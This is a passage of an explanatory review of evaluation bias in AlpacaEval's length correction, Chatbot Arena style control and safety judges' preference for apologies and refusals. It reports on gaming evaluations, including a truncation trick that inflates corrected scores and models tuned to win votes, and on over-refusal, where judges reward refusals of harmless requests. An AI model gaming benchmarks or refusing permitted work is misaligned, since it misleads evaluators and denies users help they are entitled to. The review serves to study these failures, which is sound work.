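The correction changed the ranking most for models that wrote briefly. GPT-4-0613's answers averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. A preference-tuned version of the open model Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4-0613. Proprietary models generally gained, and preference-tuned open models lost the most. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers, perhaps unintentionally.

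The paper's main evidence that the new ranking is better is that it agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena, the public ranking based on human votes. Across the 38 models that appear on both lists, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With that many models, a correlation of 0.94 means that a model typically sits about four places away from its position in Chatbot Arena, and 0.98 means about two. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07, so the improvement is probably real but falls just short of the usual standard of p < 0.05.

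The table also allows a rough check that doesn't depend on Chatbot Arena. The regression predicts that GPT-4-0613 would win 30.2% of the time if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. When Dubois and colleagues asked it for more detail, it won 23.2% of the time. These figures need not conflict, because its detailed answers may still have been shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. For Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, the prediction is within about a percentage point of the actual win rate for detailed answers.

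### A safeguard against truncated answers

A correction that helps short answers creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the few answers that clearly beat the comparison model's at about the same length, and cut all the others to a few characters. The shortened answers lose, but because the full-length ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

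Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4. The damaged answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which a simple version of the correction raised to 25.9%. As a safeguard, they added a weak penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model first and uses length only to explain the remainder. This reduced the score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models with unaltered answers. The score is still more than three times the raw figure, but GPT-4's ordinary answers get 30% to 38% after correction, depending on the version, so a developer who did this would get a lower score even without the safeguard.

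"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also compares its method with two simpler ones that others had proposed. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Length balancing averages the win rate on questions where the model's answer was longer with the win rate on those where it was shorter. In the table, sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's score across the concise, standard and detailed prompts, divided by its average score.

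| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to length prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing fails badly because one of its two groups can be tiny. If a model wrote a longer answer on only five questions and won all five, those five questions would count for half of its score.

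### When length is part of the quality

Answer length is a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the verdict, because the model determines the length and the length affects the judge. It is not a confounder, which would affect both the supposed cause and the outcome, because it doesn't influence which model someone decides to test. Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an undesirable mediator. Their corrected score estimates the model's direct effect on the verdict, meaning its influence by routes other than length.

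Correcting for length makes sense if longer answers score higher only because the judge is biased toward length. But an answer can also be longer because it contains more useful content. If a model adds a missing step to a proof, the answer gets longer and better, and a regression that holds length constant will discount some of the improvement.

This is quite likely because of how the regression estimates φ. For each model, it uses whether the judge favored the model's answers more on questions where the model wrote more, relative to GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose a judge ignores length, and a model writes long answers on subjects it handles well and short ones on subjects it handles badly. The model will win more often with its long answers, φ will be positive, and the correction will lower the model's score for a bias the judge doesn't have. In the invented example above, if half of the coefficient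 of 0.8 came from useful content, a correction that removed only the other half would give a win rate of 50.1% instead of 42.6%.

Some evidence suggests that length is often a proxy for quality. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own answers, found that judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but the link effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores, so the judges were rewarding length about as much as people did. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did not favour detail more strongly than human raters. The regression result doesn't prove that the longer answers were better, because people may have the same bias. But subtracting the effect of length from those judges' scores would have moved the scores away from the human ones.

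The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests the opposite, since a correction that mostly removed real quality should have made the ranking worse. Both results can be true, because the leaderboard included models with very long answers that people didn't rate as highly as the judge did. For such a list, a rough correction is better than none, but it can still underrate a particular model whose answers are longer because they contain more information.

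The correction also gives each model a single length coefficient for all 805 instructions. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length varied even among three creative prompts, so one coefficient can't be right for a travel blog, a chemistry question and a piece of code. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also objects that the adjustment is learned across all the examples together and may not hold for any given prompt. Its experiments tested reward models, which score answers during training. For these models, a general correction for length could remove the overall correlation between score and length but still fail or overcorrect when the task was to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt.

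The method also uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which average about 2,000 characters, as the standard for length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if they wrote equally long answers is a simplifying assumption. The comparison doesn't establish how long an answer should be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the shortest adequate answer to each of 304 simple requests, such as the capital of a country or a one-line command, and counted how many extra characters 76 models produced. The median excess varied by an order of magnitude between models. A length-controlled win rate can't show this excess because it neither rewards short answers nor penalizes long ones.

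### Models that never write short answers

The regression can estimate how a model would do with answers of ordinary length only if the data include some. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this requirement, which is called positivity in causal inference. Here it means that each model must produce some answers that are longer than the comparison model's and some that are shorter. If a model's answers are always longer, the data contain no information about how it performs at equal length.

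If every answer from a model is at least two standard deviations longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, tanh is between 0.96 and 1 for all of them, so the length term is nearly constant. The model term is also constant, so the data can only determine the sum of the two. In the invented example, where that sum was 0.31, a model term of −0.3 with a length term of 0.61 fits the verdicts just as well as a model term of 0.31 with no length effect, but the corrected win rates are 42.6% and 57.7%. The choice between them then depends on the penalties on the coefficients. The safeguard against truncation probably makes the problem worse, because it favours explanations that attribute the result to the model rather than to length.

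D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 20 ways. One version, trained to imitate answers by GPT-4 Turbo, wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than the original model's. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On MixEval-Hard, a test of questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points, while the version that did best there gained 7.7.

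They say they only suspect this, and they didn't check whether the model's answers were always longer than the comparison model's. Another plausible explanation is that a GPT-4 Turbo judge may favor a model that has learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo. Very long answers also don't always get past the correction. Four of their other versions wrote at least 2,500 characters more than the original, and their corrected win rates changed by between −22.3 and +1.9 points. They suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers, so that the regression has some to estimate from.

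*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer examples of odd behaviour. The researchers trained small open models in several rounds on pairs of answers rated by GPT-4o, which they also used as the AlpacaEval judge. Their version of Mistral 7B went from 1,375 characters per answer to 7,506. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5%, and its corrected win rate was 18.4%. Either the fivefold increase in length did not affect the judge's ratings, or the regression did not detect the effect.

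Two of their Llama models had even stranger results when tested against GPT-4-0613. One was trained with the full procedure, and the other without example answers by GPT-4o.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 5,324 characters | 64.2% | 69.5% |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 2,648 characters | 66.2% | 55.4% |

The raw scores are too close to separate the two models, but the corrected scores put the first one 14 points ahead, although its answers are twice as long. The correction could raise the score of such a wordy model only if the judge gave its longest answers the lowest scores. That would happen if some of them rambled on until they hit the length limit. In a similar run, about 5% of answers reached the limit or came close to it. The regression would then treat the penalty for rambling as an effect of length and remove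 it, so the corrected score would leave out a real fault. Tsai and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but they warn that nobody has validated the correction for answers this long.

### The corrected score in 2025 and 2026

The corrected win rate is most common in papers on preference training, where a new method usually has to beat direct preference optimisation and its variants. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, made it their primary measure on AlpacaEval because preference training can lengthen answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does the same, citing the judges' preference for long answers. Beyond AlpacaEval, *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the regression to answers tailored to individual users.

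However, scores with the same name are often not comparable. *PLC-DPO* (2026) used only the first 200 of the 805 instructions to save money, which roughly doubles the sampling error. Tsai and colleagues replaced both the judge and the comparison model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses all 805 instructions, but the judge is GPT-4.1 mini, each model is compared with its own untrained version, and the score is a raw win rate. The prompt tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer, in place of a statistical correction.

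Some of this variety is unavoidable because the original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two shutdown dates for it, 26 March and 23 October 2026, and both have passed. Researchers can still compare against its stored answers but can't use it to judge new ones. OpenAI also plans to shut down two likely substitutes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027.

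Changing the judge matters because the correlation of 0.98 was measured with the original set-up. Tsai and colleagues say nobody has shown that it holds for their own scores, which use another judge and another comparison model. Some results are reassuring. Dubois and colleagues got the same order for five models when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large was the judge, and in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) the ranking of training methods by corrected win rate was the same with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. These are small sets of models, though, and three of the judges come from one company. Results were less reassuring for Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark that had used the same retired judge. When Qu and colleagues rescored some published models with GPT-4.1, every preference-trained model scored below the model it had started from, and the order was quite different from the one in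 earlier papers.

Small differences in the corrected score also deserve less trust than they get. Tsai and colleagues note that the standard error AlpacaEval reports for it, at most 0.26 points in their tests, measures only how well the regression fits. The sampling error of their raw win rates was as high as 1.9 points, and correcting for length doesn't make the 805 questions more representative or the judge more consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same AlpacaEval answers ten times with identical settings, and about 5% of its verdicts flipped. Length control changes only the total score, not the individual verdicts. Ayyagari also tried two length adjustments, and in one of 15 comparisons between models, a disagreement between judges disappeared under only one of them.

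### Hedges, caveats and tone

The regression's only measure of style is length in characters, so the correction's effect on cautious writing depends on how much length the caution adds. An apology like the one in the paracetamol example adds about 37 characters. If the standard deviation of the length difference is 1,000 characters and φ is 0.8, those characters change the length term by 0.03, which is worth less than one percentage point. If the judge rewards or penalizes apologies, almost all of that effect will remain in the corrected score. The same is true of a brief hedge, and of a change from a blunt tone to a gentle one, which may not alter the length at all.

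With long caveats, the correction may instead take away too much. The padded answer about paracetamol and the one with a caveat had the same number of words, so the regression would adjust for them in nearly the same way, even though only the caveat adds anything useful. A model that adds a paragraph of warnings to every answer will lose whatever advantage the extra length gave it, and may also lose some of the credit for warnings that were needed.

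If a safety-trained model's higher win rate survives length control, longer answers alone don't explain it, but an apologetic opening or a careful manner still could. If the model also gains on safety, the correction has no bearing on that gain. In the project's documentation, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, the developers warn that the benchmark doesn't measure the risks a model could cause and that its judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues suggest handling other biases, such as a liking for lists, by adding further terms to the regression. That requires choosing which features to count and having a program that can count them.

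## Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, which show the styles people favour but not whether model judges favour them too. These preferences matter for evaluating judges because researchers often check judges against such votes, and that check can't reveal a bias that judges and voters share.

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and now calls itself Arena. Anyone can vote, and the models' names appear only afterwards, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. By 22 November 2026 the text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

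### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

In August 2024 the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to explain two puzzling results. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method it used, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

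The β values are the models' strengths, as before. The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The other three features are counted from the answers' Markdown, the plain-text markup that chat websites display as formatting. Each γ is the effect of one feature on the vote and is the same for every model. The regression finds the β and γ values that together make the votes most probable, and the β values give the style-controlled ranking.

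The length feature starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 600 and 300 tokens, this is 300 / 900, or 0.33. The feature lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the ratio of the lengths. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then standardises the feature, so that γ₁ gives the effect of one standard deviation.

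AlpacaEval's length feature uses the absolute difference, so 300 extra tokens count the same whether the other answer has 300 tokens or 3,000. LMSYS's feature falls from 0.33 to 0.05 between those two cases. This seems closer to how people notice length, though LMSYS offers that as an intuition and didn't test it.

AlpacaEval also estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while LMSYS uses one for all of them. With a shared coefficient, it matters less if a model never writes short answers, because the effect of length can be estimated from other models' answers. The drawback is that a model whose answers are long because they contain more information loses as much as one that pads.

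### How much voters like length

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, which is equivalent to a 43-point Elo advantage. Having one standard deviation more lists raises the chance to only 50.8%. An answer that is one standard deviation higher on all four features should win about 58% of the time.

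The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists. Soumik's audit suggests that formatting may influence model judges more than it influences people, but it compared plain prose with text full of headings and lists, which may be a bigger difference than one standard deviation on the Arena.

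The preference for length seems to have lasted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable in votes up to July 2025.

Voters elsewhere also prefer longer answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs a similar ranking inside its chat application, where users compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures don't separate the effect of length from that of model quality, but users still preferred longer answers when Scale AI controlled for which models had written them. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

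Dubois and colleagues validated AlpacaEval's length correction against Chatbot Arena before style control existed, so the correlation of 0.98 measures agreement with voters who themselves favoured longer answers. The correction still brought AlpacaEval closer to those voters, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length even more than they did.

### Changes in the ranking

The table shows how six models moved when LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both.

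| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style seemed to explain part of both puzzles. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini fell five places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. The changes were similar on a subset of harder questions, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for first.

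Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in score could move a model past several others. Grok-2-mini's fall of 12 places doesn't mean that style accounted for most of its strength.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A model's change in score depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's style differs from its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus presumably used little formatting. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients also reflect some of its effect, which makes the adjustment larger.

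Style control also changed Scale AI's ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved into first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but fell back to ninth when the regression also included length and loading time.

### Tone and emoji

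In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues on the Arena team extended the method to cover tone. They counted the emoji in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive or critical. They ran one regression with these features added to the existing four, and another with tone and emoji alone.

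| Feature | With length and formatting | Tone and emoji alone |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters liked friendly answers a little more than neutral ones, and emoji made almost no difference. Length still mattered far more, with a coefficient of 0.238. When Chen and colleagues controlled for all the style features at once, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

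The effect looks much larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't adjust for which model wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues had noticed that recent models seemed more expressive than their predecessors, so a cheerful answer may often have come from a better model. The coefficients are more reliable because the regression also estimates each model's strength.

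Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insulting answer. Because the same label can describe a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another, a single coefficient averages the two effects.

None of the five labels describes caution. A warning could be friendly, neutral or dismissive, and so could a confident answer. The tone coefficients are therefore poor evidence about hedges and caveats.

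### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how far a developer could get by aiming at voters' preferences. In its launch announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The site's operators then said that the Maverick on their leaderboard was a customised model, optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

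The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this version fell from second to fifth with style control. The operators added the ordinary public version separately, and by October 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked it 86th for text. Many newer models had joined by then, but it also ranked ten places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before.

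Style control evidently accounted for only part of what had made the experimental version popular. It counts tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists, but a model can please voters in other ways. However, the customisation may also have made the answers more useful, so the gap between the two versions isn't a pure measure of style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem went beyond Meta, because some companies could test many models privately and publish only selected scores. Picking the most popular of several versions selects for whatever voters like, including features that nobody has thought to put in the regression. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several unreleased variants. But if a developer gives voters early access to a model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test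 the public version.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena still uses style control for some of its rankings. It publishes those for text, vision, search and document questions both with and without it, according to Arena's announcement of a public dataset of past leaderboards. Its other rankings, such as those for web development and image generation, come in a single version.

The text ranking that visitors see first is probably the style-controlled one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company decided to show the search ranking without style control by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently. The change would make little sense if the other rankings were already shown without style control. In a later bug report, *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti complained that a model in the website's top ten was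 missing from the style-controlled data. An Arena maintainer updated the data without questioning the comparison between the website and that data.

The standard correction does not seem to include tone. Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but the data that LMArena released in July 2025 list only token and formatting counts as inputs to style control. The changelog since then contains no mention of adding tone or emoji.

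Arena has used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, so people have position bias too. Voters also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

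These corrections matter because the best models have similar scores. In the ranking of 22 November 2026, first place was 26 points ahead of tenth. If the length coefficient is still near its 2024 value, a model whose answers are consistently a standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose about 43 points through style control, enough to move the leader out of the top ten.

### Longer because better

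Whether such a model deserves to lose those points depends on why voters preferred its answers. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. It compared answers as models wrote them, without changing their length to see how the votes changed. Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can therefore penalise length that comes from useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and also more likely to be correct.

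If half of the length coefficient reflects useful content, a model with consistently longer answers would lose about 22 points that it had earned, slightly more than the 20 points between first and fifth place in November 2026. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to determine how much of the coefficient reflects useful content. Such a trial could show some voters the original answer and others a version with the same content in fewer words.

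Scale AI's control for loading time has the same weakness. Models that reason before answering are slower, so the control lowers their scores even if the reasoning helped. With loading time as the only control, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons first fell from second to seventh. Direct comparisons between Claude models with and without this reasoning showed that it helped on harder questions, though Scale AI's users asked relatively few of those.

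Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality in another way, using 98,000 of LMArena's released votes. Liu predicted the winner of each comparison from 11 features of the text, without using the models' identities. Given a randomly chosen winning answer and a randomly chosen losing answer, the prediction ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the most useful feature. A score for flattery had no detectable effect.

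When Liu then looked only at comparisons between models with similar overall win rates, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the advantage of long answers in the full data apparently came from stronger models writing more. LMSYS's regression controls for this by estimating each model's strength alongside the effect of style, but it can't control for a model writing more on the questions it answers best.

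Among these evenly matched models, the style-based prediction ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for a prediction based on the models' overall win rates. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides close contests is too strong, because the style-based figure is only 8.5 percentage points better than guessing, and formatting may itself make an answer easier to use.

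### Refusals and caveats

LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible feature for the regression, but neither its own regression nor the one by Chen and colleagues includes them. Liu's 11 features include a hedging score, but the post doesn't report a result for it. These analyses therefore don't show whether voters reward or punish caution after controlling for length.

Omitting a variable for refusals from the regression can distort the ranking, because refusals are usually short. Suppose one model refuses in 40 tokens and the other answers in 400. The length feature is −360 / 440, or −0.82. If its standard deviation is 0.33, an invented but plausible figure, the refusal is about 2.5 standard deviations shorter. With a coefficient of 0.249, length alone would give it a 35% chance of winning against an equally strong model. When the refusal loses, the regression attributes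 part of the loss to its length. A model that often refuses harmless questions could therefore rise under style control, although voters had good reason to reject its answers.

Caveats have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Adding a 60-token warning to a 400-token answer gives a length feature of 60 / 860, or 0.07. On the same assumptions, the extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, and style control removes that advantage. If voters found the warning useful or irritating for reasons other than its length, that effect stays in the model's score.

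A term for refusal words would help, but it would need careful interpretation. "I'm sorry" can introduce a refusal or a complete answer, so a simple count would mix the two. Controlling for refusals would also treat them as a matter of style, although refusing a harmless question is unhelpful and refusing a dangerous one may be right.

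## Apologies, refusals and warnings in safety judgments

Most experiments so far asked judges which answer was better in general. When researchers ask which answer is safer, an apology sways the verdict far more than extra length does. The main evidence comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who altered answers one feature at a time and showed them to eleven judges, all models from 2023 or 2024.

Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, with half of the data in the last category. Five chatbots answered the prompts, which produced 2,303 pairs of answers, and annotators marked the safer answer in each pair.

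### An apology in front of an unchanged answer

To test apologies, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a fixed sentence to the start of an answer, saying that the chatbot was sorry and could not respond, and left the rest unchanged. In their example, the sentence comes before a set of tweets promoting the chemtrails conspiracy theory. To test length, they had the model Command R make each answer wordier without changing its meaning or adding information.

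They ran two tests with each alteration. In the tie test, the judge compares an answer with its own altered copy. Neither version is safer, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the share of comparisons won by the altered copy minus the share won by the original, as in Soumik's length-preference score, but in percentage points. A judge scores 0 if it always declares a tie or picks the two versions equally often.

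The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation because the two answers come from different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant calculated one model's win rate, altered all of that model's answers, and had the judge compare the pairs again. They then did the same with the other model's answers and averaged the two changes in win rate. If the judge ignores the alteration, the win rate should barely change.

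| Judge | Apology: tie test | Apology: win-rate shift | Length: tie test | Length: win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 |
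| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

GPT-4 Turbo must have called the apologetic copy safer in at least 97% of comparisons to score 97. But the tie test measures how often a judge prefers the apology, not how strongly. A judge with only a slight preference for the apology would score 100 if it always acted on that preference. A slight preference is just about defensible, since the apology at least signals to the reader that something is wrong with the request.

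The win-rate test better shows how strong the effect is, because the apology has to outweigh real differences between two answers. The apology still moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 13. Repeating the same judgments without any alteration moved win rates by at most 0.6 points, so these shifts are not noise. If two models were evenly matched, a 15-point shift would give one of them a 65% win rate, a gap of about 0.62 in the logistic model, even though its answers were no safer.

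Chatbots often close a refusal by offering to help with something else, but adding such an offer moved no judge's win rates by more than two points. Fake citations slightly hurt the answers that contained them. The apology sentence both expresses regret and announces a refusal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "sorry" from that of "cannot respond".

Command R favoured answers without apologies, while Command R Plus almost always correctly called a tie. Both models come from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work, but Command R's bias against apologies makes it hard to credit the company's general practices for Command R Plus's result. The usual check against human verdicts would not have exposed the problem of apology bias. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators more often than any other single judge, at 71%, but still had a net preference of 66 points for the apology.

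Chatbots sometimes give a warning before complying with a harmful request. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that several national AI safety institutes ran on two open models in ten languages. In some languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Kiswahili, answers opened with a warning and then gave partial or suggestive harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check model judges on "subtle/mixed-signal harms".

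Judges probably more often compare two harmless answers, one that apologises and refuses and one that finds a safe way to help. The two should tie on safety, but a judge that behaves like GPT-4 Turbo would usually pick the refusal, so the model that refuses more would look safer than it is.

### Longer answers did not look safer

Judges do not appear to treat length as a sign of safety. In the tie test, seven of the eleven judges leaned against the wordier copies, and only Llama 3 70B and Command R leaned clearly towards them. Command R had written the longer versions itself, so its result may reflect a bias towards its own output. In the win-rate test, every shift was below 2.5 points, and none favoured the longer answers.

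GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own more detailed answers as AlpacaEval's judge, but when the same version judged safety here, the longer copies lost by a net 25 points. The safety question may explain the reversal, but so may the padding, which added no information, whereas the extra words on AlpacaEval usually did.

The negative scores should be interpreted cautiously. The judges' prompt included a hint that a longer paraphrase should tie, but no equivalent hint for apologies. This could have pulled the length scores towards zero, though it can't explain why many fell below it. The rewriting may also have made some answers worse. In the chemtrails example, the longer version changed "clear" evidence to "irrefutable" evidence, and a judge could reasonably call the stronger claim less safe.

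The averages could also hide opposite effects if extra words make a refusal look more responsible and a harmful answer look more harmful. Because the published scores combine both kinds of answer, they show that judges don't generally rate longer answers as safer, but judges might still prefer longer refusals.

### What panels of judges fixed

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also grouped judges into panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel combined Command R Plus, which most of the alterations had affected little, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which agreed well with the annotators and favored answers in opposite positions. This panel was much less sensitive to the alterations than the typical single judge and agreed with the annotators 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. But apologies and answer position still affected its verdicts.

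Voting cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and two of these three judges favored apologies. Llama 3 70B must have chosen the apologetic copy at least 66% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet at least 46%. If their choices were independent, both chose it in at least 30% of comparisons, outvoting Command R Plus each time. Adding a judge that penalizes apologies, such as Command R, might bring the score closer to zero, but that judge's choices would also depend on the apology and not only on the content.

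They suggest asking the judge narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, or having it reason before it chooses. They did not test either idea.

### Real refusals, judged by models and by users

An answer that apologizes and then complies is a trick answer. For genuine refusals, the most useful evidence comes from *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), in which GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. The judges used MT-Bench's comparison prompt, which doesn't mention safety.

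A classifier sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines because the request may be harmful, illegal or improper. In a technical refusal, it declines because it can't do what the user wants, for example when it has no live data. In a disclaimer, it raises the same kinds of concern but still answers at least part of the question. The classifier was trained on 3,500 answers that Pasch labelled by hand, and it classified about 88% of answers correctly.

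The table shows how often each type won. The figures in brackets leave out ties.

| Type of answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Ethical refusal | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% (53%) | 46% (50%) | 49% (50%) |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% (43%) | 43% (47%) | 44% (45%) |

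Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were. This ratio overstates the gap because users declared many more ties, which lowers all of their win rates. With ties excluded, ethical refusals still won 38% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and only 14% of those judged by users. For technical refusals, the figures were 31% with GPT-4o and 26% with users.

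Pasch also ran regressions that control for both answers' length and similarity to the question. An ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalized technical refusals more.

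Both judges penalised ethical refusals less than users did, even though nobody had asked about safety. These refusals still lost more often than they won with either judge. Pasch attributes the difference from users to safety training, which teaches models to treat such refusals as good behaviour, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

### Whose verdict should count

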